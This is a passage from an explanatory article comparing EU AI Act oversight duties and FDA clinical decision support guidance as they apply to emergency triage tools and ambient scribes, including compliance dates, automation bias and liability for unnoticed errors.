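### What the supplier must build and the hospital must do

Article 14 of the Act applies mainly to suppliers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The system must enable the people who oversee it to:

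1. understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. interrupt it safely.

The second item is hard to build into software. A supplier could make the nurse enter her own triage level before she sees the tool's, or it could print a warning in the manual, which is much cheaper. Article 14 doesn't require either method.

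Article 26 covers the organisation using the system, in this case the hospital. The hospital must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell patients that the system is helping to make decisions about them. If the hospital has reason to think the system endangers patients even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately.

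Some of these duties would make a difference on shift. A night nurse who needed a manager's permission to move the 70-year-old woman with diabetes from level 3 to level 2 would lack the authority that Article 26 requires. The logs could help a reviewer find out what the tool had suggested if the woman came back two days later.

The monitoring duty is vaguer. Article 26 requires hospitals to base their monitoring on the supplier's instructions, but doesn't specify how many charts they must read or how often. The Commission must publish guidance on suppliers' own monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, but suppliers won't have to use its template.

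Employers that use any kind of AI system, including scribes, already have a weaker duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The AI Act originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, only requires them to take measures to support its development. The stricter wording might not have prevented many mistakes, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors.

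### Which date applies to a triage tool that is also a medical device

The Omnibus, signed on 8 July 2026, also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the original dates as August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

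A triage tool can be in both groups, because EU device law usually requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Article 113 sets a date for each group but has no rule for tools in both. Under the Omnibus, such a tool needs the assessment in device law, but that doesn't determine which date applies.

On the plain wording of Article 113, the duties apply to a triage tool from 2 December 2027, because triage is listed in Annex III and the article makes no exception for devices. There is some support for the later date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* assigns December 2027 to "stand-alone" systems and August 2028 to those embedded in products such as medical devices, and the Commission's draft guidelines also describe Annex III systems as stand-alone. But Article 113 doesn't use that word. A hospital should plan for December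 2027 unless the Commission or a court decides otherwise.

Tools already on the market get longer to comply. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model afterwards, and the duties don't apply until the design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The grace period gives suppliers a reason to leave a design alone, but an unchanged tool can still get worse, as the sepsis alert that Kopanitsa followed did over two years.

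The rules may change again. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

### When the FDA leaves software alone

In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet all four conditions explained in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in force since 29 January.

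1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss, such as symptoms or a single laboratory result.
3. It gives a clinician recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

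For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that suppliers explain in plain language which data the software uses, how they developed it and how well it performed in tests. The output should also show when data are missing or corrupted. The woman's doctor would have learned from such a notice that her lactate result had never reached the sepsis model.

The FDA holds that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the fourth condition, because an explanation doesn't help a clinician who has no time to read it. It also cites automation bias, since people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they have to act urgently. Several paired examples in the guidance show how much this judgment depends on the time available.

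| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

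The examples in the left-hand column come from the latest revision. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options generally failed the third condition. Since 6 January 2026, the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The revision also moved the exclusion of time-critical software from the third condition, where it was in 2022 (JD Supra, *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*), to the fourth. The version of 29 January only deleted a leftover reference to the exclusion. The move makes little difference to emergency departments because software has to meet all four conditions.

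FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, and that assessment seems right for urgent care. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA didn't ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

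### A suggested triage level and a scribe's note

A tool that suggests a triage level from one set of vital signs may well meet the FDA's first condition, because the agency generally doesn't count single routine measurements as a pattern. It would probably fail the fourth, because the nurse has to act on the level within minutes. The guidance doesn't mention triage levels, but the software it classes as a device includes a stroke algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a patient and a program that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician. The second description fits the Epic model and San Diego's COMPOSER. A product can be a device in this sense without the FDA having reviewed it. The guidance interprets a binding law but is not itself binding.

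An ambient scribe that only drafts notes makes no recommendations, so it probably falls outside device regulation. The FDA also lists patient summaries and discharge papers among the functions that can qualify as non-device decision support. If the scribe also suggests a diagnosis, that function has to qualify separately, and a suggestion to treat for sepsis immediately would not qualify.

In the EU, a scribe isn't on the Annex III list, and one that only documents a visit is probably not a medical device. Its supplier may have to mark the text as AI-generated in a form that software can read. It is unclear whether this rule, which exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, covers clinical notes. The deadline for products on the market before August 2026 is 2 December 2026.

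| | Suggested triage level | Ambient scribe's note |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk under Annex III | Usually not high-risk |
| High-risk duties start | 2 December 2027 on the plain wording | None, unless the scribe forms part of a high-risk system or is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| FDA | Device, because the decision is urgent | Probably not a device if it only documents |
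| Human oversight that these rules require | In the EU, trained staff with authority to overrule | None specific to scribes |

Regulators classify software by its purpose and by how urgently someone will act on its output. This is a sensible way to identify tools that can do harm within minutes, but it misses errors that do harm later. Both sets of rules would largely exclude the note that left out the woman's anticoagulant, although that omission could harm her as badly as a wrong triage level.

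### A right to overrule, and seconds to use it

There are good reasons to rely on clinicians. A nurse can see grey skin that no tool has recorded and correct a wrong level before it causes harm. Outside review of every program would delay useful ones, which matters because unaided staff miss many of the sickest patients. Suppliers also rely on staff. Epic's advice to disregard some scores from the first hour works only if someone at the bedside knows about it.

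The best argument against relying on clinicians to catch AI errors in an emergency is in the FDA's guidance, which says they are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The experiments with planted errors support this argument, since even experienced readers accepted many wrong suggestions.

Suppose a triage nurse sees 12 patients an hour. Changing a triage level takes one click, but comparing a patient's medicines with the pharmacy records takes 90 seconds, which adds up to 18 minutes of every hour if the nurse does it for everyone. Article 14 ensures that the nurse can change the level, but having time for the checks depends on whether the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough staff, which the Act doesn't specify.

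For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for triage. Having a second nurse assess every patient would be too slow, but the Act could have required this whenever the tool suggests a less urgent level than the first nurse does.

The right to overrule an AI system does not help staff when the system fails to raise an alert. Of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, only monitoring can reveal such failures, and only if it includes patients the system did not flag.

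The FDA treats software used for urgent decisions as a device, so part of the checking happens before sale. That makes sense when nobody can check the output at the bedside. But it doesn't give the nurse any more time, and a test before sale can't catch a problem that arises a year later, when the hospital's laboratory renames a data field.

### Who answers for an error that nobody noticed

Suppose the tool suggests level 3 for the woman, the nurse accepts it, and she deteriorates in the waiting room. Once the high-risk duties apply, the supplier answers to EU authorities for the tool's design, and the hospital answers to them for training staff, assigning people to oversee the tool, and monitoring it. Who compensates the patient is outside the AI Act's scope and depends largely on national law, including whether the nurse acted as a reasonably careful nurse would have. US state malpractice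 law usually holds clinicians to a similar standard.

A lawyer can use the nurse's right to overrule the AI against her by arguing that she was free to choose level 2. That would be fair if the woman's confusion was obvious and the nurse ignored it, but much less fair if the only sign of the error was in a record she had no time to open. The hospital's logs and staffing records for that hour would help to tell these cases apart.

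The doctor who signed the scribe's note bears responsibility first, since his signature makes the text his own. The supplier may also be liable if the product was defective. A revised EU product liability directive, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and doesn't require the patient to prove negligence. The patient would still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which will be hard unless the hospital has kept the original draft.
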